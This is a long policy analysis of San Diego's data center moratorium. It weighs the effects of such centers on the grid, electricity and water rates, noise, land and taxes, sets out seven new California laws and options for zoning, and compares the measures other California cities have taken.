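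Data centers can also strain the grid by disconnecting suddenly. In 2024 lightning struck a transmission line in Virginia, and 60 data centers abruptly switched to their own backup power. Grid operators had to act quickly to prevent blackouts, because supply and demand must constantly match. The Imperial Valley utility's deputy power manager told KPBS that the incident was one reason for the utility's new rules. San Diego's small data centers are very unlikely to have that effect, but a 400 MW one might if its protective equipment reacted the same way.

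### Whether residents' bills would rise

A big new customer can raise or lower other people's electric bills. Much of what San Diegans pay goes toward things that cost about the same however much power they use, such as wires and wildfire protection.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells 1 million megawatt-hours, so it must charge $100 for each to cover those costs. A data center then buys another 200,000 megawatt-hours. If the utility needs no new equipment, the charge falls to about $83 for everyone. But if new lines and substations add $30 million a year and all customers share the cost, the charge rises to about $108. Existing customers save money only if the new costs stay below $20 million a year. The real savings would probably be smaller, since large customers usually pay less per megawatt-hour than homes do, partly because they take power at high voltage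 and make little use of neighborhood wires.

San Diego is in some ways a good candidate for savings. SDG&E's rates are almost two and a half times the national average, according to KPBS's *Why your San Diego electric bill is so high right now* (2026). SDG&E spokesperson Anthony Wagner blamed this partly on customers' low electricity use, which spreads fixed costs over fewer kilowatt-hours. He estimated that rates would fall by over 50% if consumption were closer to the national average.

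That estimate looks high. Going from the county's 6,375 kilowatt-hours per home to the roughly 10,950 implied by the Congressional Research Service figure would cut rates by about 42%, even if all of the utility's costs were fixed. Wagner may have counted only the power households buy from the grid, leaving out what many use from their own solar panels. But his basic point is right. Wildfire protection was one of the biggest long-term causes of higher rates he listed, and a data center near downtown would help pay for it without adding much to its cost.

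PG&E, the utility for much of northern and central California, has made this argument to win support for data centers. It estimates that each gigawatt (1,000 MW) of data center load could lower its rates by 1% to 2%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Utilities Have a Solution to Soaring Energy Prices* (2026). SDG&E is much smaller, so a 400 MW load would raise or lower its rates by more than the same load would at PG&E.

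Ryan Hledik of the Brattle Group, an economics consultancy, said that nationally, the states and utilities where demand grew fastest over the past five or six years also tended to be where prices fell the most after inflation. But low or falling prices may have attracted some of the new customers. Hledik also said the savings come when a utility has spare capacity and can add load without major upgrades. That may not be the case around Old Town.

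Residents are at risk if SDG&E builds for a data center that never opens or that uses much less power than promised. California utilities have reported data center requests totaling 18.7 gigawatts, but the state expects only 4 to 6 gigawatts of demand by 2040, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Data centers for AI could nearly triple San José's energy use* (2025). The Public Advocates Office, the state's consumer watchdog for utilities, warned that ratepayers could end up paying for upgrades "that may not be needed for many years — or at all."

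Power supply carries a similar risk. City energy officials in San José told a public forum in 2025 that they were reluctant to buy more electricity until they knew which data centers would go ahead. San Diego Community Power would face the same decision if it agreed to supply a 400 MW customer. If it bought too little power in advance, it might have to pay high prices later, and if the project collapsed, it might have to resell what it had bought at a loss.

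SDG&E already charges new customers for some of the work needed to connect them. Under its line extension rules, which state regulators approve, a business generally pays for work on its own property, such as trenches and conduit. It also pays any line extension cost above an allowance, which SDG&E bases on the revenue it expects from the customer, so a data center with a very large expected bill could qualify for a large allowance. Work farther away on the shared grid is harder to charge to one customer. Ratepayers across most of California share the cost of the highest-voltage transmission lines.

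Connecting new customers can still leave other customers with a large bill. In April 2025, SDG&E asked for permission to record and recover about $310 million in capital costs for connecting new load, according to a proposed decision from the California Public Utilities Commission. Data centers draw only 25 MW in the region, so they are not the main reason for the request, which covers ordinary growth such as new homes and car chargers.

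County staff reported that the utilities believe local data center growth won't raise rates. That is believable for the slow growth the region has had, since a few more 1 MW data centers would barely affect the grid, but less so for a single 400 MW customer. The county supervisors seem to have had doubts too. Five weeks after the staff report, they backed SB 886, the state bill on data centers' grid costs, according to Supervisor Terra Lawson-Remer's office. SDG&E told Elmer that a new state law would require developers to pay for the upgrades, though regulators would need a couple of years to put it into effect.

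The Imperial Valley utility's rules offer stronger protection. Its large customers have to pay for the infrastructure they need, commit to 15 years of service and pay a minimum charge every month. A developer who overestimated its needs would still owe the minimum, so other customers would carry less of the risk. With terms like these and enough spare capacity, a data center in San Diego could well lower bills, but the council had good reason to worry without them.

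High rates also help explain why San Diego has so few data centers. An operator using 3.5 million megawatt-hours a year pays about $35 million more for each extra cent per kilowatt-hour. A company that can put its servers almost anywhere has a strong incentive to choose a cheaper utility.

### Ten acre-feet or 5,600

In the county's report, staff estimated that data centers would use about 10 acre-feet of water a year, but gave an upper case of 5 million gallons a day. An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons, so the upper case comes to about 5,600 acre-feet a year, or 560 times the estimate.

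The low figure of 10 acre-feet is based on a forecast that the region will add hardly any data centers. That was reasonable in July, when San Diego had only small data centers and no public proposal for anything bigger. A 400 MW project would invalidate the forecast, so the figure is not evidence that such a project would need little water.

The upper case is close to what a 400 MW data center would need if it got rid of all its heat by evaporating water. It would produce 400 million joules of heat every second, and evaporating a kilogram of water carries away about 2.4 million joules. It would therefore have to evaporate roughly 165 kilograms a second, or about 3.8 million gallons a day. Evaporation makes the water left in the cooling tower saltier, so operators have to drain some of it and add fresh water, which could bring the total to about 5 million gallons a day.

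Few data centers would use that much water every day. Servers do not always run at full power, and outside air can carry off some of the heat on cool days, which are common on San Diego's coast. Yearly use would therefore probably be below 5,600 acre-feet even with evaporative cooling, though demand on the hottest days could come close to the daily maximum.

Other designs use very little water. In a closed loop, the same liquid circulates past the chips and through outdoor radiators, where fans cool it. The operator fills the loop once and tops it up occasionally. The term "closed loop" can be misleading, however, because some systems with a sealed indoor loop still cool it by evaporating water outdoors. A planner reviewing a project would need to ask how the system releases heat outside the building.

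Dry cooling normally uses more electricity than evaporative cooling, especially in hot weather, and the fans can add noise. Requiring it would save water but somewhat increase demand on SDG&E's grid at the time of year when the grid has the least spare capacity. Some operators use dry cooling on most days and evaporation during heat waves. Recycled water is another option where the pipes exist. The first phase of Pure Water, San Diego's program to purify wastewater for drinking, is designed to produce 30 million gallons a day, so the county's upper estimate of water use would equal a sixth of that output.

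The 5,600 acre-feet is about 1.2% of the region's projected demand for 2030. That is a lot for one customer, but it would not leave San Diego short of water in an ordinary year. The San Diego County Water Authority, the region's wholesaler, has recently had more water than its member agencies wanted to buy and has looked for buyers elsewhere. This surplus may not last, because much of the supply comes from the overused Colorado River. Like the electric grid, water systems have high fixed costs, so a new customer could help keep rates down.

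If each of the 8,900 homes in the developers' 2024 plan for the Navy site used 100 to 200 gallons of water a day, together they would use about 1,000 to 2,000 acre-feet a year. A 400 MW data center could use several times as much with evaporative cooling, or far less than the homes with dry cooling. The city could therefore address most of Gloria's concern about water by regulating how data centers are cooled, but his concern about electricity is harder to address through design.

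### Generators, noise and batteries

A 400 MW data center with diesel backup for its whole load would need about 130 generators of 3 MW each, plus a few spares. Diesel exhaust contains soot, which can cause cancer, and nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. The generators would be idle most of the time, but operators have to test them, and a long power cut could require all of them to run at once.

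The San Diego County Air Pollution Control District requires permits for large stationary engines. State rules generally allow a new emergency diesel generator to run no more than 50 hours a year for testing and maintenance, but they do not limit its hours in real emergencies. The Clean Air Act generally requires federal facilities to obey state and local air pollution rules, so these limits would probably apply on the Navy's land even though the city's zoning does not.

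However, the rules apply to each engine separately, and a huge data center has many engines. If the operator tested 130 generators one at a time for half an hour a month, an engine would be running for about 65 hours every month. Neighbors might notice that even if every engine met its own limit. San Diego would not issue the air permits, so its main role would be deciding how far the engines had to be from homes.

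The largest projects may also face state review. The California Energy Commission licenses fuel-burning power plants of 50 MW or more, and it has treated the backup generators at big Silicon Valley data centers as such plants. Plants under 100 MW can apply for an exemption. A 400 MW data center with diesel backup for its full load would be too big to qualify, so even on an industrial lot in San Diego it would probably face a state review that a warehouse there would not. The many data centers that need less than 50 MW would avoid it.

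Some companies have used gas turbines to run data centers full time while waiting for a grid connection. Elmer mentioned Elon Musk's project in Tennessee as an example of what people fear. Turbines running day and night would produce far more pollution than emergency generators and need much stricter air permits in San Diego. The Manchester emails included questions about grid power, so there is no sign that the company planned to run turbines full time at the Navy site.

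Noise is a more constant problem because the cooling equipment runs all night. San Diego's noise ordinance limits the average sound in an industrial zone to 75 decibels at any hour. In a single-family zone the limit is 50 decibels during the day and 40 from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Where two zones meet, the city uses the average of the two limits, so at night a data center on the edge of an industrial zone could legally produce 57.5 decibels, about as loud as a conversation, at its boundary with houses.

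Like most noise rules, the ordinance measures sound on a scale that gives little weight to low frequencies, so a deep, steady hum can annoy people even when the measured level is low. San Diego can already stop a data center that is simply loud, but the ordinance may not do much about the kind of hum that has caused complaints elsewhere.

The freeway and the airport already make the Navy site noisy, so a data center's hum might not stand out much during the day. But the airport bars most departures between 11:30 p.m. and 6:30 a.m., and the data center would keep running through those quieter hours.

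The main fire risk comes from lithium-ion batteries, which can overheat, release toxic gases and reignite after firefighters think the fire is out. In May 2024 a fire at the Gateway battery storage plant in Otay Mesa, near the Mexican border, flared up repeatedly for days. California's fire code has rules for battery installations, including spacing, fire detection and ventilation.

A data center's batteries can be fairly small if they only have to power it until the generators start. Five minutes at 400 megawatts takes about 33 megawatt-hours, compared with roughly 250 at Gateway. But Elo-Rivera's amendment calls for only clean energy, and replacing the diesel generators with batteries that last eight hours would take 3,200 megawatt-hours, almost thirteen times Gateway's capacity. Cleaner backup power could therefore increase the fire risk and require more land. The council will have to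 choose between diesel generators and those drawbacks, or accept a shorter period of backup.

### Land that could hold homes

A 400 MW data center would be hard to fit on the Navy's 70-acre campus. Rucci's 330 MW project in Imperial County would occupy 75 acres, including its batteries, generators and substation. At the same density, 400 MW would need about 91 acres. The developers would have to build upward, which is possible, or build a smaller data center. They would also need space for the Navy's headquarters and the homes they have promised.

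The 2024 plan had 18.4 million square feet of private development, according to GlobeSt. It averaged about 127 homes per acre across the 70-acre site, even with the Navy's buildings on some of the land. If a data center took 20 acres and the developers did not replace those homes elsewhere, San Diego could lose roughly 2,500 of the 8,900 planned homes. All 8,900 homes would draw about 6.5 MW on average at the county's 2020 rate of use, and the data center could need about 60 times as much.

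The council could worry more about jobs than homes on the industrial lots that the moratorium covers. Industrial land is scarce in San Diego, and a data center that outbid a shipbuilding supplier or biotechnology manufacturer might employ fewer people on the same lot.

### Jobs and taxes

Construction unions have been the most active defenders of data centers in Southern California. Building a data center employs electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers, often for several years if the campus opens in phases. In July, Sean Ellis, vice president of the Imperial County Building and Construction Trades Council, warned the Calipatria city council that a ban was "just going to hurt you guys," according to KPBS's *After months of public outcry, Imperial Valley cities are hitting the brakes* (2026). He expected a ban to send the work elsewhere.

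Ellis's argument is more persuasive in Calipatria, a small farm town where few other projects of that size are likely. At the Navy site, the alternative is thousands of homes, two hotels and a large amount of office space. Building those would also keep construction workers busy for years. On a vacant industrial lot that nobody else wants, a data center could bring San Diego's building trades work they would not otherwise get.

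There are far fewer permanent jobs. A large data center usually employs between several dozen and a few hundred people, including technicians, engineers and guards. Many of the jobs pay well, and some don't require a university degree. The supercomputer center's project includes a program to train people from disadvantaged communities for these jobs, Bruch reported. But NAVWAR alone employs about 5,000 people on the Navy campus, and a laboratory or factory normally employs many more people per acre than a data center.

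Tax revenue is a better argument for data centers. Santa Clara's 56 data centers bring its general fund $35 million a year, or $625,000 per data center and about $263 per resident. San Diego has more than ten times as many people, so the same $35 million would come to about $25 per resident. It would be less than 2% of the city's general fund, which is over $2 billion.

The data centers that bring Santa Clara income have also strained its power supply. The city-owned utility, Silicon Valley Power, stopped taking applications for new data centers in 2023 because of the demand for power, according to KTVU's *San Francisco approves, other cities consider bans and reviews*. The city is now starting a year-long review of data centers' effects. Data centers were using 60% of the city's electricity by 2024, and rates were rising as the utility spent heavily on transmission lines and other equipment,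 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Explosion of power-hungry data centers could derail California clean energy goals* (2024). Even with so many data centers, Silicon Valley Power still charges households much less than PG&E does in neighboring San José.

San Diego could not simply copy Santa Clara, because a private company, SDG&E, owns San Diego's grid. The city collects a franchise fee based on SDG&E's sales, but profits from selling more power would go to the company's shareholders. Most of the tax revenue would probably come from property tax, which in California is about 1% of assessed value a year and covers a company's servers as well as its buildings. The city receives a little under a fifth of that tax, and schools, the county and other local agencies share the rest.

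An AI data center could still produce a lot of property tax. Industry estimates put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center at around $50 billion, including the chips. At that rate, a 400 MW data center might be worth $20 billion when new and produce about $200 million a year in property tax. Perhaps $35 million of that would go to the city, as much as Santa Clara gets from all 56 of its data centers. The tax would fall quickly as the chips aged unless the owner kept replacing them. A data center full of ordinary servers would be worth much less, and the tax on a private tenant's interest in Navy land could differ from the tax on a private lot.

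Campillo's view of the costs and benefits is therefore hard to support for every data center. One with dry cooling, on an industrial lot well away from homes, could pay the city a useful sum without using much water, if its owner paid for the grid upgrades. His view fits the Navy site better, because a data center there could displace homes and the city would have little say over its design.

Companies in the business accept at least part of the case for conditions. Arquelle Shaw, who runs the Americas division of the data center company Equinix, said in January that it was up to the industry to cover its share of costs, according to Broadband Breakfast. PG&E's Mike Medeiros promised "tens of thousands of jobs and billions in local revenue" from data center growth, but PG&E earns more when it builds more, and most of those jobs would presumably be in construction. Shaw's promise is easier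 for San Diego to use, because the city can ask a developer to agree in a contract to cover its share of costs.

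## The permanent rules meant to replace the moratorium

If the council extends the moratorium once, San Diego will have until about autumn 2027 to write permanent rules for data centers. Most of these rules will go into the land development code, whose table of permitted uses does not list data centers. Seven new state laws take effect before that deadline and settle some issues the council would otherwise have to decide.

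### From the working group to a new code

By 5 December there was no public sign that the city had named the members of its Data Center Stakeholder Working Group or that the group had met. If the staff's 180 days began with Gloria's order, 43 had passed.

KPBS described the recommendations due in April as preliminary, so staff may give the council options rather than a finished ordinance. The amendments must then go through the usual process for changing the code. Staff draft the wording and decide how much environmental review it needs. The Planning Commission, whose members the mayor appoints, holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, which the council can reject. The council holds its own hearing and votes twice, at separate meetings. The mayor can veto the amendments, but six of the nine council members can override a veto.

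To have new rules in force before a first extension runs out, the council needs to take its final vote by about 26 September 2027. Because the council usually recesses in August, the Planning Commission would probably have to hold its hearing by July. That would leave staff only two or three months to turn the April recommendations into a legal text.

Two outside bodies may also review the amendments. The county's airport authority checks whether zoning changes near airports fit its safety and noise plans, and much of San Diego's industrial land is near an airport. The California Coastal Commission has to certify zoning changes before they take effect in the coastal zone, which includes parts of Barrio Logan and Sorrento Valley, both of which have industrial land. Certification can take many months, so the moratorium could end first, leaving the old rules in force near the coast. But most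 new buildings in the coastal zone need a coastal development permit, which is discretionary, so developers would be less likely to be able to build by right there than inland.

### The seven state laws

Governor Newsom signed all seven laws on 21 September 2026. CalMatters' *Newsom Clamps Down on California Data Centers* (2026) groups them as three on electricity costs, three on disclosure and one on environmental review. The bill numbers below match the list in CBS News' *California enacts data center laws giving communities more control over facilities*. The laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but several have later deadlines.

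| Law | Subject | Who has to act | Later dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 887 | Environmental review | Cities and counties | None for ordinary projects |
| AB 2469 | Water plans, jobs information and the cost of water works | Developers, before a city or county approves a permit | Water scarcity plans from 1 January 2028 |
| AB 2619 | Expected and actual water use | Data center owners and operators | None |
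| AB 1577 | Energy use and noise | Owners and operators of data centers of 10 MW or more | State assessment of electricity demand in 2029 |
| SB 886 | Cost of connecting to the grid | California Public Utilities Commission | New rates or rules by 1 January 2028 |
| AB 2383 | Rates for delivering and generating power | Public Utilities Commission and power suppliers | Some suppliers' rates by 1 January 2028 |
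| SB 1168 | Study of data center rates | Public Utilities Commission | No deadline |

SB 887 ends categorical exemptions from environmental review for private data centers. According to the text on GovBuddy, the law keeps the exemptions for some other facilities, including publicly funded research centers and those of private nonprofit universities. A university in San Diego could therefore still use an exemption for a small computing building, but a biotechnology company could not.

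The law also lets the governor certify a data center for what KALW's *Governor Newsom signs bundle of data center regulations* (2026) describes as expedited judicial review, meaning that courts would handle a lawsuit over its environmental study more quickly. To qualify, the developer has to pay for its grid connection in advance, use recycled water or waterless cooling, and run the data center entirely on zero-carbon electricity within five years. It also has to install enough zero-carbon storage to run the data center at full power for four hours. A 400 MW data center would need 1,600 megawatt-hours of batteries, more than six times the capacity of the Gateway plant that burned in Otay Mesa. The city would normally have to confirm that a project met these conditions before the governor could certify it.

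AB 2469 will probably change San Diego's permitting the most because it covers ministerial permits as well as discretionary ones. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2469* (2026), a city can't approve a permit for a new data center, or for an expansion that raises its peak water use, until the developer provides information including expected water use, efficiency measures, and details of the jobs, wages and benefits. The developer must also provide a water supply assessment, which studies whether there will be enough water over the next 20 years, including dry years. California normally requires one for projects on the scale of 500 homes. The developer must also pay the full cost of any pipes, treatment or storage that the water supplier decides the project needs.

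The law expressly applies to charter cities such as San Diego. It sets no minimum project size and does not define "data center," so a company adding a 1 MW server building might need the same assessment as one building a campus.

Associations representing California's cities and counties opposed the bill. LAist's *Newsom vetoed a data center water bill last year* quotes their complaint that it "undermines local governments' ability to protect and represent their communities." But the signed version leaves the decision with the city, and it doesn't entitle a developer to a permit even if the developer provides everything on the list.

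AB 2619 requires data center owners to estimate their water use for the busiest day, the busiest month and an average year before they apply for a business license or permit, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2619* (2026). At each renewal, they must report the previous year's actual water use and their type of cooling system. They do this under penalty of perjury. San Diego runs its own water system, so it will receive the estimates both as a water supplier and as the licensing city.

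Legislators removed a section that would have had state agencies write guidance to help cities use this information. Michael Kiparsky, who directs a water institute at the University of California, Berkeley, expects small communities to struggle to assess the risks even with better data, according to CalMatters. San Diego has more staff and expertise than most cities, but the law doesn't limit water use, so the council will have to set any limit itself.

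The local reporting requirement in AB 1577 might not help San Diego at all under the city's current code. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1577* (2026), an applicant must give the city estimates of its yearly electricity use, its on-site generation, and its average and maximum noise at the loudest point on the property line. But the law defines the local agency as one with *discretionary* authority over the data center, so a developer building by right could argue that it owed the city no estimates. This is one practical reason to require a discretionary permit. The law also exempts data centers below 10 MW, which probably includes the region's existing ones.

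The package of state laws will give a city like San Diego more information and, in most cases, an environmental study, but the laws don't specify which zones should allow data centers or how far from homes the centers should be. CBS News therefore overstated their effect when it reported that the package would expand local oversight of sites and zoning variances. San Jose's mayor, Matt Mahan, was more accurate in saying that the state had "ceded the responsibility to localities," as quoted in San Jose Inside's *City of San José Invites Residents to Help Regulate Data Center Development*.

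### What counts as a data center

The simplest available definition of a data center is the one in SB 887, which San Francisco used for its moratorium. Adopting it would spare developers from having to meet different tests for environmental review and zoning. But Manatt noted that it could also cover in-house computing, so San Diego might copy San Francisco's exemption for accessory uses.

SB 887 usefully treats buildings on adjoining lots under common ownership or control as one facility, even if a public road runs between them. Without such a rule, a developer could split a 60 MW campus into four 15 MW buildings, each below a 20 MW threshold.

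The choice of threshold matters because San Diego's data centers are small. Under San Jose's 20 MW threshold, a 19 MW data center would be exempt from the new rules even though it would increase the region's total data center demand by about three-quarters. A 2 MW threshold, the lowest in AB 2619, would exempt a typical existing data center in San Diego but cover almost anything much larger.

Electrical capacity is a better guide than server count to the strain on the grid and the amount of heat to remove. AB 2619's largest category includes any data center with more than 10,000 servers or more than 25 MW. Ten thousand ordinary servers at 500 watts each draw only 5 MW, while a server packed with AI chips can draw 10 kilowatts, so 2,500 of those would reach 25 MW. The code would also have to count later expansions, or an operator could open at 19 MW and add more every few years.

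The council could also avoid the argument over what to call a facility. Legal 500 reports that San Jose's draft covers both data centers and research and development facilities once they reach 20 MW. A similar rule would help in San Diego, where a company training AI models might otherwise apply under the "Research & Development" entry.

### Zones and permits

San Diego could close the by-right gap by adding one line for data centers to its table of uses. The line would have a "C," for conditional use permit, in the industrial zones and a dash, meaning not permitted, everywhere else. The city could then approve a data center only if it found that the project was appropriate for its location and would not harm public health, safety or welfare.

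San Diego County already works roughly this way in its unincorporated areas. It would require a major use permit for a large data center, and officials would consider whether the project's size and operation suited its neighbors, whether public services and utilities were sufficient, and how the project would affect the character of the area. They could examine a project closely without rules written specifically for data centers.

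The county supervisors were not sure this was enough. When they ordered their study in January 2026, they cited their experience with battery storage, which had also arrived before the county had specific rules for it. The San Diego County Board of Supervisors' *Minute Order No. 4* (2026) warned that a standard permit process "won't necessarily protect ratepayers" or water supplies. The board budgeted $150,000 for the work and asked staff to consider:

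- limits on water use, or on-site recycling
- payment by developers for new utility equipment
- contributions to programs that help people pay their bills
- on-site power generation
- restrictions near homes, schools, day care and senior care centers, and hospitals
- standards for setbacks, height, lighting and landscaping

The resulting July report listed options including changes to land use policy, legislative advocacy and workforce programs, according to San Diego County's *Report Back on the Impacts of Large AI Data Centers Now Available*. In August, the supervisors took up the legislative option by backing SB 886 and SB 887, Supervisor Terra Lawson-Remer's office announced. The county would need to hold a new public hearing to change its own land use rules, so for now it still relies on the major use permit.

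The city could copy the county's approach quickly, and officials could respond to each site, but people would know less in advance about what they can build. A developer might spend a year on plans before learning that the city thought its cooling system was too noisy, and neighbors would have to make the same arguments at every hearing. The clear standards that Gloria wants would require more detailed rules.

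The council could combine the two. It might let data centers under 2 MW open by right with fixed limits on noise and water, require a conditional use permit for larger ones, and prohibit the largest. It would also have to choose who decides on the permits. San Diego's code sends some conditional use permits to a hearing officer on the city staff, some to the Planning Commission and some to the council. Sending every data center to the council would give residents the most political influence but make the outcome harder for a developer to predict.

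### San Jose's draft standards

San Jose is further along and has more at stake, with 11 data center applications under review this autumn. Mahan and three council members asked staff in May 2026 to write standards. The city held listening sessions and smaller meetings with residents, unions, environmental groups and developers from August through September. It planned to bring a final draft to the council for a vote in December, about seven months after the request. San Diego's plan would take about eleven months, though the city is starting with less experience.

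The draft standards would require data centers to run entirely on carbon-neutral electricity, ban open-loop cooling and require the cleanest backup generators, according to CBS News' *San Jose may pause data center approvals*. They would also limit noise, water use and energy use, and require operators to keep monitoring all three. Builders would have to pay prevailing wages, the standard local rates for each construction trade, and use a skilled and trained workforce. These rules would add to San Jose's existing controls. The city already requires a special use permit for data centers in some zones, including Combined Industrial/Commercial.

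In November, Mahan and four council members proposed pausing approvals of data centers and other large energy projects until the standards were in place. They said that allowing projects through before then would be "a profound betrayal" of the residents who had helped write the standards. The council planned to vote on the pause the following week, according to KALW's *Bay Area cities extend or pass new moratoriums on data centers*. It is unclear whether the pause passed.

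The San Jose council had scheduled its votes on the standards themselves for 8 and 15 December, so they were not yet in force on 5 December. Mahan and his colleagues also wanted an urgency ordinance to put them into effect immediately. Without one, an ordinance passed on 15 December would normally take effect in mid-January. With 11 applications waiting, that month could matter a great deal. A delay would matter less in San Diego, which has no known applications for land it controls, as long as its moratorium lasts.

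Much of San Jose's list would suit San Diego, but the rules would need careful wording. A ban on "open-loop" cooling might not cover systems that have a sealed indoor loop but still evaporate water outdoors. A limit on total water use per unit of electricity would be harder to evade. The county's high-end figure of 5 million gallons a day, at a data center drawing 400 MW around the clock, is about 520 gallons per megawatt-hour. A cap of 50 gallons per megawatt-hour would rule out that design and let engineers decide how to meet the limit.

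The noise estimates that AB 1577 requires use the same decibel scale as San Diego's current limits, so they could also understate a low hum. The council could add a second limit on a scale that counts low frequencies more heavily. It could also require measurements after a data center opens as well as predictions beforehand, because the predictions depend on which fans the operator expects to buy and how hard it expects to run them.

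The city can control where generators are located and could require cleaner models. San Jose's demand for the cleanest generators is easier to meet than Elo-Rivera's call for only clean energy.

### Who decides what developers pay

In its guiding amendments, the council asked that residents not pay for supplying data centers with water. The city can nearly meet this goal because it runs the water system and AB 2469 will make developers pay for the new infrastructure their projects require.

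California's constitution bars cities from regulating matters that the legislature has assigned to the Public Utilities Commission, including SDG&E's electricity rates and the terms on which it connects customers. San Diego could probably require a developer to show a signed agreement with SDG&E before getting a building permit, but the city could not write the agreement or decide how SDG&E should divide the cost of a substation.

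SB 886 gives the commission until 1 January 2028 to do much of that. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 886* (2026) requires new rates or rules to keep the costs of serving large data centers from shifting to other customers. A data center that connects directly to the high-voltage transmission system will be responsible for the transmission upgrades it needs. It can recover part of what it pays, but each year's refund can't exceed 75% of the net transmission revenue the utility receives from it. If a developer paid $100 million for upgrades and its data center brought in $20 million of that revenue a year, it could recover at most $15 million a year. A developer whose data center never reached its promised size would recover the money more slowly or get less of it back.

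A customer that leaves within 10 years, or uses less power than it should, will owe a fee at least equal to the missing revenue. For example, a customer that promised $30 million a year and left after six years would owe at least $120 million. Developers must also disclose whether they have applied to connect the same data center elsewhere, which should help utilities recognize projects that may never be built.

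These are strong protections for a project like the 400 MW proposal, which would almost certainly need a transmission connection. But they have gaps. The detailed terms apply only to data centers that sign new transmission-level agreements in or after January 2027, not to smaller ones on the neighborhood grid. The commission can assign the cost of shared transmission upgrades to a data center only as far as federal law allows. Developers also don't have to wait for the new rates, because SDG&E can ask the commission to approve an individual contract in the meantime, though that contract would have to follow the same principles.

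The other two electricity laws add less certain protection. SB 1168 directs the commission to "assess opportunities" for making data centers of any size pay a reasonable share of grid and power costs, so the commission could study the question without changing anything. The summary in GovBuddy's *SB 1168* (2026) describes surcharges on data centers' gas and electricity, but the signed text contains none.

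AB 2383 requires utilities to file separate rates for data centers. It also requires each community choice aggregator, a public agency that buys power for local customers, to adopt a rate for supplying data centers by 1 January 2028, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 2383* (2026). San Diego has a seat on the board of one such agency, San Diego Community Power, so the supply rate is the one part of a data center's electric bill that city officials can help set. They share the decision with the other member governments, and a data center might be able to buy its power from another supplier.

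Arnab Pal, who runs the clean energy group Deploy Action, told CalMatters that the laws would need "a lot of implementation on the back end." So the San Diego council may have to adopt its code before the commission finishes deciding how SDG&E should charge data centers.

### Conditions that have to match the harm

Even where San Diego can set conditions, the US Constitution limits what it can demand in return for a permit. The Supreme Court developed the test in two cases about small projects. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace their beach house with a larger one, which the commission argued would block views of the ocean. The commission would allow it only if they gave the public a path along the sand. The Court ruled that the path did nothing about the view from the street, so the demand was not linked to the harm.

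In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), an Oregon city demanded land for a bicycle path and a greenway before it would let a store expand. The Court held that a city must also show that its demand is roughly proportional to the effects of the project. It later applied these rules to demands for money. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), which concerned a California county's $23,420 traffic fee for one manufactured home, it ruled that a fee is not exempt just because legislators set it in advance for everyone.

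San Diego could therefore charge a data center for a share of new firefighting equipment if its batteries created part of the need. If the equipment cost $10 million and the data center accounted for 60% of the need, the city could defend a charge of about $6 million, but the full $10 million would be harder to justify. Charging a data center for part of all residents' electric bills would be riskier, because a large data center that had already paid for its grid upgrades might not have raised anyone's bills. The county's idea of contributions "consistent with project size" has this weakness.

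Rules about how owners use their land don't normally have to pass this test. In a 2015 case about San Jose's affordable housing rules, the California Supreme Court treated a requirement to sell some new homes at lower prices as an ordinary land use restriction, which only has to be reasonably related to the public welfare. Elo-Rivera's minimum distance between data centers and schools, parks and child care centers is also an ordinary restriction. San Diego already requires cannabis shops to be at least 1,000 feet from many of the same places.

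The required distance from schools, parks and child care centers could determine how much land is left for data centers. A 500-foot radius around a single point covers about 18 acres, a 1,000-foot radius 72 acres and a one-mile radius about 2,000 acres. The restricted area would be larger in practice, because the city would measure from the edge of a school's property and there are hundreds of these sites.

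The seven-day notice to the council is the easiest amendment to keep, since it only governs what city staff do. The clean energy amendment could be kept as a rule about what power an operator buys, but "clean, renewable energy only" is stricter than San Jose's "carbon-neutral." California does not generally count nuclear power or large dams as renewable, although neither burns fossil fuel. The council would have to decide whether to exclude them.

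The labor amendment is the most vulnerable to legal challenge. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Bragdon* (1995), the federal appeals court for the western states struck down a Contra Costa County ordinance that required prevailing wages on large private industrial projects. Courts have since read that case narrowly, so San Jose's wage rule might survive. But a requirement to sign an agreement with unions intervenes more in labor relations than a wage standard does.

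State law may achieve some of the same purpose. SB 886 requires large data center customers to certify that they meet labor provisions from California's power plant law on prevailing wages and skilled workers. Developers who want SB 887's faster court process must also sign a community benefits agreement, and unions are among the groups they can sign it with. San Diego could also seek union labor or extra payments through a development agreement. The city could ask for more in such an agreement than it could legally impose, because the company would be free to refuse.

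### Banning data centers

A ban would avoid most of these drafting problems, because the council would not need to set limits for noise or cooling or work out a fair share of the cost of a fire engine. The council could adopt a ban through the same hearings as any other code amendment, and none of the seven state laws requires a city to allow data centers.

The council would still need to define "data center", and a careless definition would do more damage in a ban than in a permit rule. A biotechnology company that was denied a conditional use permit for its computing building could revise its plans and apply again, but under a ban it would have to ask the council to change the law. The region's existing data centers could normally keep operating under the city's rules for uses that were legal when they began, but expanding would become harder, even for a 1 MW data center that had never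 drawn a complaint.

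## What other California cities have done

In April 2026, Monterey Park, a suburb of Los Angeles, became the first California city to permanently ban data centers. Coachella and Alhambra have since done the same. Many other cities have temporarily stopped approving data centers, mostly under the state law that San Diego used. A few places have relied on existing zoning rules or on their control of the electricity supply. The table shows how the main measures stood on 5 December 2026.

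| Place | Date | Tool | Duration | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monterey Park | January to June 2026 | Moratorium, council ban, then voters' ban | Until voters end it | Proposed 49.5 MW data center | In force |
| Coachella | June to August 2026 | Moratorium, then council ban | Until a council repeals it | Campus of up to six data centers | In force since about 25 September |
| Alhambra | June to November 2026 | Council ban, then voters' ban | Until voters end it | Residents' campaign | Approved by voters |
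| Oakland | October 2026 | Moratorium | To October 2027 | Requests from developers | In force |
| San Francisco | October 2026 | Moratorium | 45 days, with 10 months and 15 days more proposed | Outdated rules | Extension unconfirmed |
| Gilroy | 14 September 2026 | Moratorium | To 3 September 2027 | Amazon data center under construction | In force |
| Morgan Hill | 26 August 2026 | Moratorium | About two years | No project reported | Extended in October |
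| El Segundo | Extended 21 October 2026 | Moratorium | To September 2027 | Five-story data center, since withdrawn | In force |
| Fairfield | November 2026 | Moratorium | 45 days | No project reported | In force |
| Moreno Valley | 17 November 2026 | Moratorium | 45 days, to about 1 January 2027 | Residents' opposition | In force, with a ban planned |
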